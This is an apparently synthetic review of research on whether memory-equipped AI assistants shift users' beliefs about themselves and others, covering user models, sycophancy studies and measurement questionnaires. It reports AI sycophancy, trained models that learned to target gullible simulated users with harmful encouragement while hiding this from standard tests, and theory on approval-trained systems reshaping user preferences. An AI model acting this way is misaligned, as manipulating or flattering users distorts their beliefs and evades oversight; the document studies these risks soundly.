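# Whether AI assistants that model their users change what users believe about themselves and others, and how to monitor it

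## What assistants know about their users, and what it means for a belief to drift

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks through conversation. All three now keep notes on their users and adjust their replies to fit. A system's user model is what it stores or infers about one person (traits, preferences, views, circumstances), and personalisation is adjusting replies to that model.

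Researchers in psychology and computer science have begun to ask whether regular use of an AI assistant that models its users changes what people believe about themselves and those around them. Someone who asks an assistant for advice about a quarrel with a sister or a doubt about a career often also gets a description of themselves, and sometimes of the sister. If they come to accept that description, their beliefs have changed. The evidence is uneven on four separate questions: how often this happens, how much beliefs change, how long the change lasts and whether it does any harm.

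### Where a user model comes from

The language model inside an assistant does not normally change when somebody talks to it. It generates each reply from the text that the surrounding software supplies, so any information it has about the user must come from that text.

The most immediate source is the current conversation. An assistant can infer from a message such as "my sister still isn't speaking to me" that the user has a sister, has quarrelled with her and is probably distressed. It can tailor its next reply accordingly, even if it has no memory of past conversations. Users can also write standing instructions. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes these "custom instructions", which state what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond, from memory, which develops from conversations and other sources.

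OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed since 2024. In April 2024 the company introduced saved memories, short notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes became outdated, and ChatGPT lost anything it hadn't written down. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reads across many past chats and writes a summary of the user without being asked. The 2026 version relies mainly on this process. It also updates the summary over time, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one.

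The last source is inference, which can be wrong even when the underlying data are accurate. Woodward (2026), the Google executive in charge of the Gemini app, writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini might infer from hundreds of photographs of a user at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user is there only because their son plays. Woodward adds that Gemini may also mishandle changes in relationships, such as a divorce.

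A user model can appear in a reply as a statement about the user. A sample reply in OpenAI's announcement contains a holiday itinerary for a user who, according to ChatGPT's memory, likes wildlife photography and sleeps badly without strong air conditioning. The reply also includes the remark "your requirement is unusually strict", a small, unrequested claim about how the user compares with other people.

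### Memory in the main products in late 2026

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It does not search all of this for every reply. Users can read a summary of what it holds about them, but OpenAI warns that the summary is high-level and incomplete.

Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes during a conversation, unprompted or when the user asks. It files them under separate topics, such as the user's work, the people and places in their life and how they like to communicate. Claude does not save notes on health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user switches that on, and it never saves some information, such as immigration status.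 This design dates from August 2026. Before then, Claude summarised conversations after they ended, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

Gemini learns details and preferences from past chats. The setting is on by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, which announced the feature for all users in Canada. A separate feature, off by default, draws on a person's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. In November 2026 Google began to show users a summary of what Gemini holds about them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that it sorts the details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. A user model can also move between companies. Google's *Make the switch* describes a prompt that people can paste into a rival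 assistant to get a summary of their preferences, which they can then copy into Gemini.

The pages where users can inspect an assistant's memory show only some of the information it has about them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, checked which of a set of personal attributes appeared on these pages. In the audit's basic condition, ChatGPT displayed 39.8% of them, the companion app Replika 38.6% and Claude 25.3%, while Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot displayed none. The assistants still revealed some of the missing attributes when the auditors questioned them. These figures will soon be out of date, since the products change every few months. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (September 2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT's memory, describes Claude as relying mainly on material that users supply and manage themselves, which no longer matches Anthropic's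 help page.

### What ChatGPT wrote down about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed look at the contents of a real user model. European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations, requested their records and donated them to research. ChatGPT saves each memory by calling a separate tool, and these calls appear in the records, so the researchers could match each memory to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

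ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes without being told to. The researchers estimated this by searching users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", which turned up in only 84 cases. The search will have missed some requests, because the phrases the paper lists are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. Still, the true share is unlikely to be far off, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports a similar figure of over 95%.

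Of the notes, 52% contained what Dash and colleagues call psychological information, meaning some reference to the user's inner life. One note recorded a fear of failure, particularly over career decisions, and another that the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. The category is broad, and much of it is mundane. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to sort the notes into seven kinds of mental state, and 73% of the psychological notes fell under "desires", which covers any preference or goal. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological notes (roughly 7% of all notes) and beliefs, including beliefs about oneself, in 11% (roughly 6% of all notes). The notes included health information for about a third of the participants, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not volunteer to save sensitive details.

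The paper reports that 84% of the notes were grounded in what the user had said, but that figure is the average share of a note's words that also occur in the user's messages or in earlier notes about the same user. Counting earlier notes is generous, because a mistake in one note can then count as support for the next. The overlap with the user's own messages in the same conversation was 63%.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to judge whether each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, ChatGPT had concluded from a request for "bands like Nirvana" that the user likes Nirvana, which GPT-4o marked as weak. Some of the 9% are false alarms, because GPT-4o could not see files users had uploaded. Including these false alarms, the 9% amounts to about three notes per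 person.

A note can also accurately record what someone said and still mislead about the person. Somebody who types "I'm hopeless with money" after a bad week may not think so a month later, but a saved note would present the remark as a lasting fact in later conversations. Dash and colleagues did not test for this. Their sample was small, nearly three-quarters male and drawn almost entirely from Europe and the United States. It covers the older saved notes, not the summaries that ChatGPT now writes in the background.

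### Self-concept, social beliefs and drift

A user model is the system's picture of a person, while self-concept is what the person believes about their own traits, abilities and values, such as "I'm shy", "I'm good at my job" or "I'm someone who keeps promises". *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on technology and the self, notes that self-concept helps people act in line with their values, see their life as one continuous story and form relationships. The user model and the self-concept can disagree, usually without consequence. The concern is that the system's picture might change the person's own as it reaches them through many replies.

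Social beliefs are what a person believes about other people, including what their motives are, how well they understand the person, and whether they are worth turning to for help. These beliefs are hard to separate cleanly from self-concept. "Nobody at work understands me", for example, is a belief about both colleagues and oneself. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) defends a relational view, on which people become who they are through their dealings with parents, friends, partners and teachers. On this view, a change in how someone sees their friends is itself a change in the self. Psychologists can measure social beliefs and self-concept without settling whether this view is right, and most studies ask about the two separately.

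Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to affirm a user's views or actions whether or not this is warranted. For example, an assistant is being sycophantic if it tells a user they were right to be angry but would have said the same to the other person in the quarrel. Agreeing with a user who was right is not in itself sycophantic. Sycophancy can push a belief in the direction the user already favours, and there is some evidence that memory makes assistants more sycophantic.

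How long a change lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose a woman rates her own patience at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, talks to an assistant about her children, and then rates it at 66. If she is back at 60 the next morning, the shift was momentary. If she still answers 66 a month later without further prompting, it has lasted. Alternatively, each conversation might add only half a point, too little for any questionnaire to detect, but the half-points could add up over a year of daily use. A study of single conversations would miss this gradual change, and could make a momentary shift look lasting.

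Here, drift means a change in self-concept or social beliefs that is caused by using an assistant and either persists beyond the conversation or builds up over many conversations (the second and third patterns). Changes that would have happened without the assistant, such as those that come with aging, switching jobs or falling in love, don't count as drift.

Drift also doesn't imply harm. A man who has believed since school that he cannot do mathematics may work through a course with an assistant and find out that he can. His self-concept has drifted, and it is now more accurate. An assistant might also persuade someone that a friend's silence probably meant exhaustion and not contempt, and be right. Whether a change is pleasant doesn't settle whether it is bad. To call it bad, one has to show, for example, that the new belief is false or that it leads the person to act against their own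 interests.

### A few terms from research

Most of the evidence on drift comes from experiments, and a handful of terms recur in them.

Random assignment means that participants are given a treatment by chance instead of choosing it. Without it, if heavy users of an assistant are lonelier than light users, the assistant may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. If researchers use a coin toss to assign people to use the assistant or not, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the assistant caused it.

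The control group in an experiment does not get the treatment under study. If its members do nothing instead, the experiment measures the effect of using an assistant at all. If they talk to a neutral assistant, one built neither to affirm nor to challenge them, the experiment isolates the effect of being affirmed or challenged.

Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. With a twenty-item questionnaire, researchers have many chances to find a difference by luck, and a plan fixed in advance makes it harder to report only the differences that appeared by chance.

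Effect size measures how big a difference is, in units that can be compared across studies. The usual measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individuals vary. Suppose exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and tutored pupils average 2 points more than untutored pupils. Then d is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. A difference of 5 points would give 0.5, a medium effect. If marks follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen tutored pupil would beat a randomly chosen untutored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if tutoring had no effect. Because d is based on averages, it could be 0.2 whether every pupil gained a little or a few gained a lot.

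## Working out how an assistant could change a belief

An assistant could change what people believe about themselves in several ways, and the right test and remedy depend on which one is at work. If users come to believe an assistant's descriptions of them, a company could train it to stop describing people. That wouldn't help users whose beliefs change because of what they typed themselves. Psychologists identified most of the possible ways decades before chatbots existed, by studying teachers, friends, spouses and strangers.

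### Six routes

The most direct way an assistant could change users' beliefs about themselves is by describing them. In a 1975 experiment by Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen, schoolchildren who were repeatedly told that they were tidy dropped less litter afterwards than those told that they ought to be. An assistant does something similar when it begins advice with "as someone who avoids conflict". If users take in such descriptions, their self-concept should change on the trait the assistant named and not on others, even when researchers pick the description at random. A user who calls a description accurate may not have changed, since people readily accept vague statements that fit almost anyone (the Barnum effect).

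People's views of themselves also grow more alike when they talk, even if neither person describes the other. Welker and colleagues (2024) asked pairs of people to rate themselves before and after a conversation. Partners' ratings moved closer together, especially when they enjoyed the conversation, and researchers have since looked for the same convergence in people talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o. If it occurs, users would see themselves as more cautious after talking to a cautious assistant and more adventurous after talking to an adventurous one, even though neither assistant comments on the user.

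Affirmation can also change a belief by serving as evidence. Someone who writes "I think I handled that well" and gets agreement may count it as a second opinion. This should make them surer of their view, particularly if they consider the assistant knowledgeable, and the effect should shrink once they learn that it agrees with nearly everyone. But flattery can also work without this reasoning. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people enjoyed a computer's praise and rated the computer more highly even when they recognised the praise as insincere or inaccurate. If a warning about sycophancy doesn't reduce the effect, pleasure is a more likely explanation than inference. Du and colleagues add that other people often witness flattery between humans and may ridicule it, while an assistant's user is usually alone.

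An assistant can mislead without praising anyone or stating anything false. Suppose someone wonders whether they are ready to manage a team, and four facts about them are encouraging and two are not. A reply that covers only the four encouraging facts will leave them with too favorable a view of their readiness. The change in their belief should then depend on which facts the reply includes, and adding the missing two should undo it. Users can invite this selective emphasis by how they phrase a question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews a long line of research in which people who test a hunch look mainly for cases that fit it. For example, a user who asks "why am I so bad at keeping friends?" is requesting only evidence that they are bad at it.

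Users' own words may change their beliefs more than the assistant's replies do. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people often work out their attitudes as an observer would, from what they have said and done, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes (1978) studied a related effect, called "saying is believing", by asking people to describe a man to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him. The speakers slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and later their own memories of the man were slanted the same way. Someone who complains about a sister to a sympathetic assistant could distort their own view of her in the same way. To test this, researchers could have some people write the same messages and get no reply. If their beliefs change just as much, the writing caused the change, and a diary would have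 had the same effect.

The last way an assistant could change a belief is by comparison, which mainly affects social beliefs. People judge a relationship partly against what they are used to, a standard that the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley called the comparison level. An assistant answers at three in the morning and has no bad days, so a tired friend may come to seem inattentive without having changed. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google researchers, lists this among the risks of long-term use. If comparison is the cause, users should rate their friends lower on patience and availability, where an assistant has the advantage, but not on loyalty or practical help. Ratings of patience and availability should fall even among users who never mention their friends to the assistant.

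A single reply can involve several of these routes. An assistant responding to a message about a user's quarrel with their sister might call the user patient, agree with them, leave out the sister's side, and write in a calm tone that the user adopts. Only experiments that vary one of these at a time can separate their effects.

### Why people resist

According to William Swann's self-verification theory, people seek out and trust feedback that confirms their existing self-view, even an unflattering one, because a stable self-view makes the social world predictable. Swann and Craig Hill tested this in 1982 on people who thought of themselves as either dominant or submissive. Someone secretly working with the experimenters told each participant the opposite. Participants who had a chance to answer back mostly rejected the feedback and kept their self-view, while the self-views of those who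 didn't shifted further towards the feedback.

Users can always dispute what an assistant says about them, which should weaken the effect of descriptions it states openly. But a user model can also shape replies without appearing in them. An assistant with a note that someone is anxious about money might suggest cautious options without mentioning the note, and the user then has no description to dispute.

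Self-verification can also work against the user. Someone convinced that they are unlikeable will tend to dismiss compliments and believe anyone who agrees with them, so an assistant that affirms whatever people write would strengthen that belief. People also resist a description less when it concerns a trait they are unsure about. Flattering descriptions might therefore raise some people's self-ratings and leave others' unchanged, and an experiment that reports only the average could miss the effect.

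### A loop between the user and the user model

Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him word two awkward emails. The assistant records that he finds confrontation difficult and then offers softer wording. He uses it because it is offered, and soon he asks how to soften other messages too. The assistant treats these requests as further evidence for its note. After a few months, both the note and his own opinion of himself may describe a man who avoids confrontation, based originally on two emails.

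An assistant could change a user's belief through a loop with four steps: the assistant infers a trait, it adapts to that trait, the user responds in a way that fits the adaptation, and the assistant becomes more confident in its inference. The first step is well documented. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT writes notes about its users without being asked, sometimes based on little evidence.

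Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how models adapt. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' chatbot in place of their usual assistant, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, then gave five language models ten requests for advice, with and without the profiles. The requests came from a Reddit forum where readers judge personal conflicts, and in all ten cases the readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the person was in the wrong.

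Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time, and the profiles raised this by 45 percentage points. The rise was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 36%) and 16 points for GPT-4.1 Mini (from an already high 73%). GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change, although Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic when it received the students' full conversations instead of the profiles.

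Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profiles, may have had more influence than the information in them. The models do not seem to have flattered people more because they had more information about them. A full conversation contains more information about someone than a summary does, yet for Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini the full conversations raised sycophancy by only 2 to 12 points. Some models also became more agreeable after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

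Jain and colleagues also asked the students how closely political explanations by Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini matched their own views. Giving the models access to a student's conversations made no significant difference overall, but the explanations matched more closely when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly. A model appears to need an accurate picture of someone to mirror their politics, but not to tell them they were right in a quarrel. All five models date from 2025, and the researchers made the memory profiles with a simple method of their own, so the figures do not apply directly to current products.

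There is less evidence that users change their opinions in response to the assistant. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people to each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. In two of the three groups, a chatbot running on GPT-4o argued against the participant's opinion for at least ten minutes. In only one of these groups, the chatbot had the participant's demographic details, a short self-description and their earlier answers. The third group, the control, read a fixed statement instead.

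On a five-point scale, people who debated the standard chatbot changed their opinion by 0.12 points more than the control group, and people who debated the personalised one by 0.18 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbot's position moved by 1.20 points in the standard version and 1.46 in the personalised one, mostly towards the user. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts on both sides, but for the humans this rests on a gap of 0.06 points between two effects that could each be zero. Participants greatly underestimated how far the chatbot's position had moved. A user who doesn't notice the shift could mistake the chatbot's eventual agreement for an independent opinion.

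Assistants rarely argue with their users, so an experiment with one that does provides little evidence about the effects of agreement. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song and Yang (2026) compared opposing and supportive chatbots in an experiment with 83 people. The opposing chatbot changed participants' opinions more than the supportive one. Participants who had talked to the supportive chatbot were more likely to adopt an agreeable style in later conversations with other people, which suggests that a chatbot's manner can affect how its users behave elsewhere.

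None of these studies observed an inference about a user becoming more fixed over time. Observing this would require repeated snapshots of the user model and repeated measurements of the person it describes.

### Why training on approval could reward changing the user

Companies train assistants partly on people's judgements of their replies, and some of these judgements come from ordinary users, for example as a thumbs-up. A system that maximises approval can gain it by satisfying people's existing preferences or by changing those preferences to match its replies.

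Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem mathematically. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a system learns to choose actions that earn it the most reward, and the standard version assumes that the rule for assigning reward is fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, which they write as θ (theta) and which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. If the person judges each action at the moment it happens, the system maximises

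R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

where a₀ is the first action, θ₀ is the person's state of mind at that time, and so on. (The full version also includes the state of the world.)

In the paper's example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns him into a believer, and from then on he values each one at 100. The system breaks even after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three, so over any longer period its best policy is to convert him.

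Judging every action by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it creates another problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a user who currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking would keep encouraging that thinking, even if he would have come to question it on his own. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the system's goal. Each one either rewarded unwanted influence or made the system so cautious that in many situations its best policy was to do nothing.

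Later papers apply the argument to personalisation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant aims to satisfy the preferences it currently infers and makes no allowance for the user changing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives gradually become the user's own wishes.

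Bob's case depends on a system that plans several steps ahead, but companies mostly train assistants on immediate reactions to their replies. Denton and colleagues argue that this short horizon is a problem too, because a rating of one conversation cannot capture a slow change in someone's self-concept or relationships. Training could produce such changes without rewarding them, because nothing in the feedback penalizes them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes that developers measure how AI systems influence people's preferences over time.

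Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to do this. Even when only 2% of users gave such rewards, it learned to identify them from hints in their background that they were gullible or overdependent, and it behaved normally with everyone else. The training had in effect produced a crude user model that nobody designed. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the retrained models often scored no worse than the original. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is evidence about what models can learn, but not about how real people's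 beliefs would change.

### What ten agreements are worth

Probability theory gives a standard for how much an assistant's agreement should change a person's belief. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that they treated a colleague fairly. Over a week they ask an assistant about it ten times, and each time it agrees that they were fair.

Each reply should multiply the user's odds of having been fair by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that reply if the user was fair divided by the probability of getting it if they were not. If the user thinks the assistant agrees with people 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong, the likelihood ratio for an agreement is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. If the user starts at odds of 1 to 1, ten independent agreements raise the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1, which is a probability of about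 98%.

A better-informed user knows that the assistant agrees 95% of the time when people are right and 85% of the time when they are wrong. Each agreement now has a likelihood ratio of only 1.12, so ten of them multiply the odds by about 3 and raise the user's confidence to 75%. An objection is far more informative, because the assistant objects to 5% of people who are right and 15% of people who are wrong, which divides the odds by three. After nine agreements and one objection, the user's confidence would be 48%, slightly below where it started.

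Even 75% is too high. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the replies are independent, like the verdicts of ten colleagues who each saw what happened and did not confer. The assistant's ten replies all come from one model with the same training, and they are based only on the user's account. The assistant's memory may also contain its earlier verdict. If it agreed the first time, it will probably agree again whether or not the user was fair. If the first reply completely determined the other nine, ten agreements would be no more evidence than one, and the user should be 53% confident. The right figure is between 53% and 75%, and it is lower the more the replies depend on each other.

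### Testing whether agreement misleads people

Batista and Griffiths tested how people respond to selective evidence, using a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people are tempted to guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". After a guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied another sequence, such as 8-10-12, which fits the narrow guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't. Participants made three guesses and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100.

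| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers, regardless of the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. In both groups, participants grew more confident, and over 90% ended up with the wrong rule.

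The result for confidence is more solid than the result for discovery. The difference in discovery rates between people whose sequences fitted their guess and people whose sequences contradicted it (8.4% against 14.1%) could be chance, so the evidence that confirmation hinders discovery comes mainly from the comparison with people who saw random even numbers. More people in that group also dropped out before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess).

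Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that selective evidence can mislead people who reason perfectly. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that one explanation is right and a 40% chance that another is. Each names one explanation to a chatbot, chosen at random with those probabilities, so about 60 name the first and 40 the second. The chatbot then gives each person a stream of examples selected to fit their guess, which the person assumes are a fair sample. Nearly everyone becomes certain of the explanation they named, so the group is still split about 60 to 40 and is no closer to the truth.

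Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a longer exchange, in which the user's changing belief affects what they write next. The simulated user updates perfectly by Bayes' rule and starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question. In a set fraction of each conversation's 100 rounds, the chatbot gives whatever reply best supports the view the user has just expressed. In the rest, it reports a randomly chosen relevant fact. The researchers count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user at any point becomes at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

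This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens in half of conversations with one that panders in every round and can make things up. Even pandering in one round in ten raises the rate significantly.

Chandra and colleagues then test two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts makes spirals rarer but does not eliminate them, because it can still choose which facts to mention. Telling users that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and letting them estimate how sycophantic it is during the conversation, makes spirals much rarer. These informed users are most at risk from moderate sycophancy, since they quickly notice a chatbot that panders in most of its replies. Selected facts also mislead them more often than made-up claims do, probably because the selection is harder to detect.

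The simulated users have no information except what the chatbot gives them. Real people can ask a friend or remember how they behaved last year, so the danger for anyone who does is probably lower than in the simulation.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general spiral. Roughly 1,500 Americans each faced ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. They indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, the chat brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked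 249 researchers to predict the outcome, 82% expected the chat to drive people apart.

Participants also saw a more sycophantic version of the chatbot, in which 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning. It had no significant effect in either direction. Sycophancy therefore pulls people towards what they already favour, but other influences outweighed this pull with the ordinary chatbot. The most likely of these influences is useful information, since the chats also made answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did, which fits the idea that selective emphasis matters more than praise.

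Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect some flattery and discount it, much like the better-informed user in the worked example. Participants who used AI tools less than once a week converged less, as this explanation predicts, but frequent and infrequent users may differ in other ways.

These results are compatible with the puzzle experiment, because a sycophantic adviser can be worse than an impartial one and still better than none. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with an unbiased source of evidence, and none of their participants worked without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no advice.

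Assistants may be more likely to mislead users about themselves and their friends than about investments and tax bills. Conlon and Schwardmann measured decisions made minutes after a chat, and they acknowledge that sycophancy might have stronger effects in matters closer to people's identity. The advice may also help less, because the assistant knows things about tax that the user doesn't, but almost everything it knows about whether the user is a good friend comes from the user. It therefore has much less information it could use to correct them.

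## Choosing what to measure

Studies of drift rely mainly on questionnaires, because there is seldom a right answer to check when someone says that they are patient or that their friends don't understand them. Each questionnaire detects some kinds of change and misses others, and a score can change even when the belief behind it hasn't.

### Questions about the self

The simplest method is to have people rate themselves on a list of traits. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to rate from 0 to 100 how well each of 20 traits, including "cheerful", "organized" and "jealous", described them. Participants then talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o and rated themselves again. The researchers picked traits that earlier work had found likely to shift in a short conversation. This makes the list sensitive,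 but a shift on these traits doesn't show that the rest of a person's self-concept is as easy to change. The list also omits abilities and appearance. Nearly every word on it is clearly a compliment or a criticism, so anyone who feels a little better about themselves may change many ratings at once.

Big Five inventories measure broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They use several statements about typical behaviour for each trait, which reduces random error. Psychologists designed them to capture stable differences between people, so the inventories suit a study lasting months better than one lasting ten minutes. They can miss a change in a narrow belief. For example, someone who has come to think they are bad at keeping friends might respond to every statement about extraversion as before.

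Self-concept clarity is how definite and consistent a person's self-view is, whatever its content. Jennifer Campbell and colleagues published the usual scale in 1996. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, reproduces all twelve of its statements. Ten of them describe confusion, such as "My beliefs about myself seem to change very frequently", and disagreeing with them raises the score. A higher score isn't always better, because an assistant could raise it by giving someone a simple but false account of themselves, or lower it by leading them to question a mistaken self-image.

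Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can handle tasks and difficulties. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured it with a general scale in the first and last of five daily sessions with a chatbot. A general scale can miss a loss of confidence in one activity, such as writing a difficult message without help, so researchers who expect an effect on a particular activity should ask about that activity too.

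Better-than-average ratings have people compare themselves with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used two versions, one comparing participants with the average person and the other with people in their own lives. A higher rating on the second version is ambiguous, because participants may think more of themselves or less of the people they know. Having them rate themselves and those people separately would show which changed. The response format also affects the results. In *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation*, participants overrated themselves when they estimated their rank and underrated themselves when they estimated their score.

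### Values and the circle they form

Values are the broad goals that guide a person's choices. The standard questionnaire is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). Respondents read 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values, and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them.

Schwartz's theory arranges these values in a circle. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* explains that values close together correlate more positively than distant ones. The values form four groups: openness to change (such as independence and novelty), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security and tradition) and self-transcendence (caring for others and for nature). Openness lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. If someone's priorities really shift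 towards achievement, power should tend to gain importance too, while caring for others loses some relative to the rest. A jump in one value is more likely to be noise if its neighbours don't change.

People use rating scales differently, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their score on each value. If Ana gives achievement a 5 and averages 4 overall, while Ben gives it a 4 and averages 3, both score +1 and have the same priority. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how well chatbots infer values from casual conversation, makes this correction. So do Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, who then combine the four groups into one measure of personal against social focus:

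personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The multipliers are the number of descriptions behind each score, and zero means equal weight on both sides.

The correction makes the scores add up to roughly zero, so when one rises, others must fall. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants' corrected self-transcendence scores fell after a conversation with a chatbot, although their original ratings barely changed. Anyone who saw only the corrected scores might conclude that the participants had come to care less about others.

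Rahman and colleagues measured values three times in under an hour, so they divided the questionnaire into three sets of 19 descriptions to avoid repeating any. In a trial with 100 people, average scores for some value groups differed between sets by up to 0.37 points, about as large as the shift in personal focus they later found. To avoid mistaking these differences for changes in values, they adjusted for them and varied the order of the sets between participants.

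### Questions about other people

Most measures of social beliefs consist of one question or a few, written for a particular study. Ibrahim and colleagues used several of the measures below, and Akbulut and colleagues asked how comfortable people were seeking advice.

| Measure | What participants judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | How far the other person in a conflict is at fault | Whether the blame is deserved |
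| Perspective-taking | How far they considered the other person's view | Whether they got that view right |
| Expected effort | How hard it would be to make a chosen friend, partner or relative understand | How the conversation actually goes |
| Satisfaction | How satisfying their contact with people is | Whether the contact got worse or their expectations rose |
| Trust | How far they can rely on other people | A change towards one particular person |
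| Comfort asking for advice | How comfortable they would be asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert | Whether they do ask |

Researchers have to choose between asking about a named person and asking about people in general. A question about one friend can detect a change that affects only that friendship, but the answer also depends on what the friend did that week. General scales avoid this problem but give less detail. For instance, the *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) used the Liking People Scale, which measures how much someone likes spending time with others.

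Measuring trust takes particular care because the scales used in studies of AI usually measure trust in the assistant. Rahman and colleagues, for example, had participants rate how much they trusted the AI's performance and morals. Such ratings could rise without any change in how much people trust each other.

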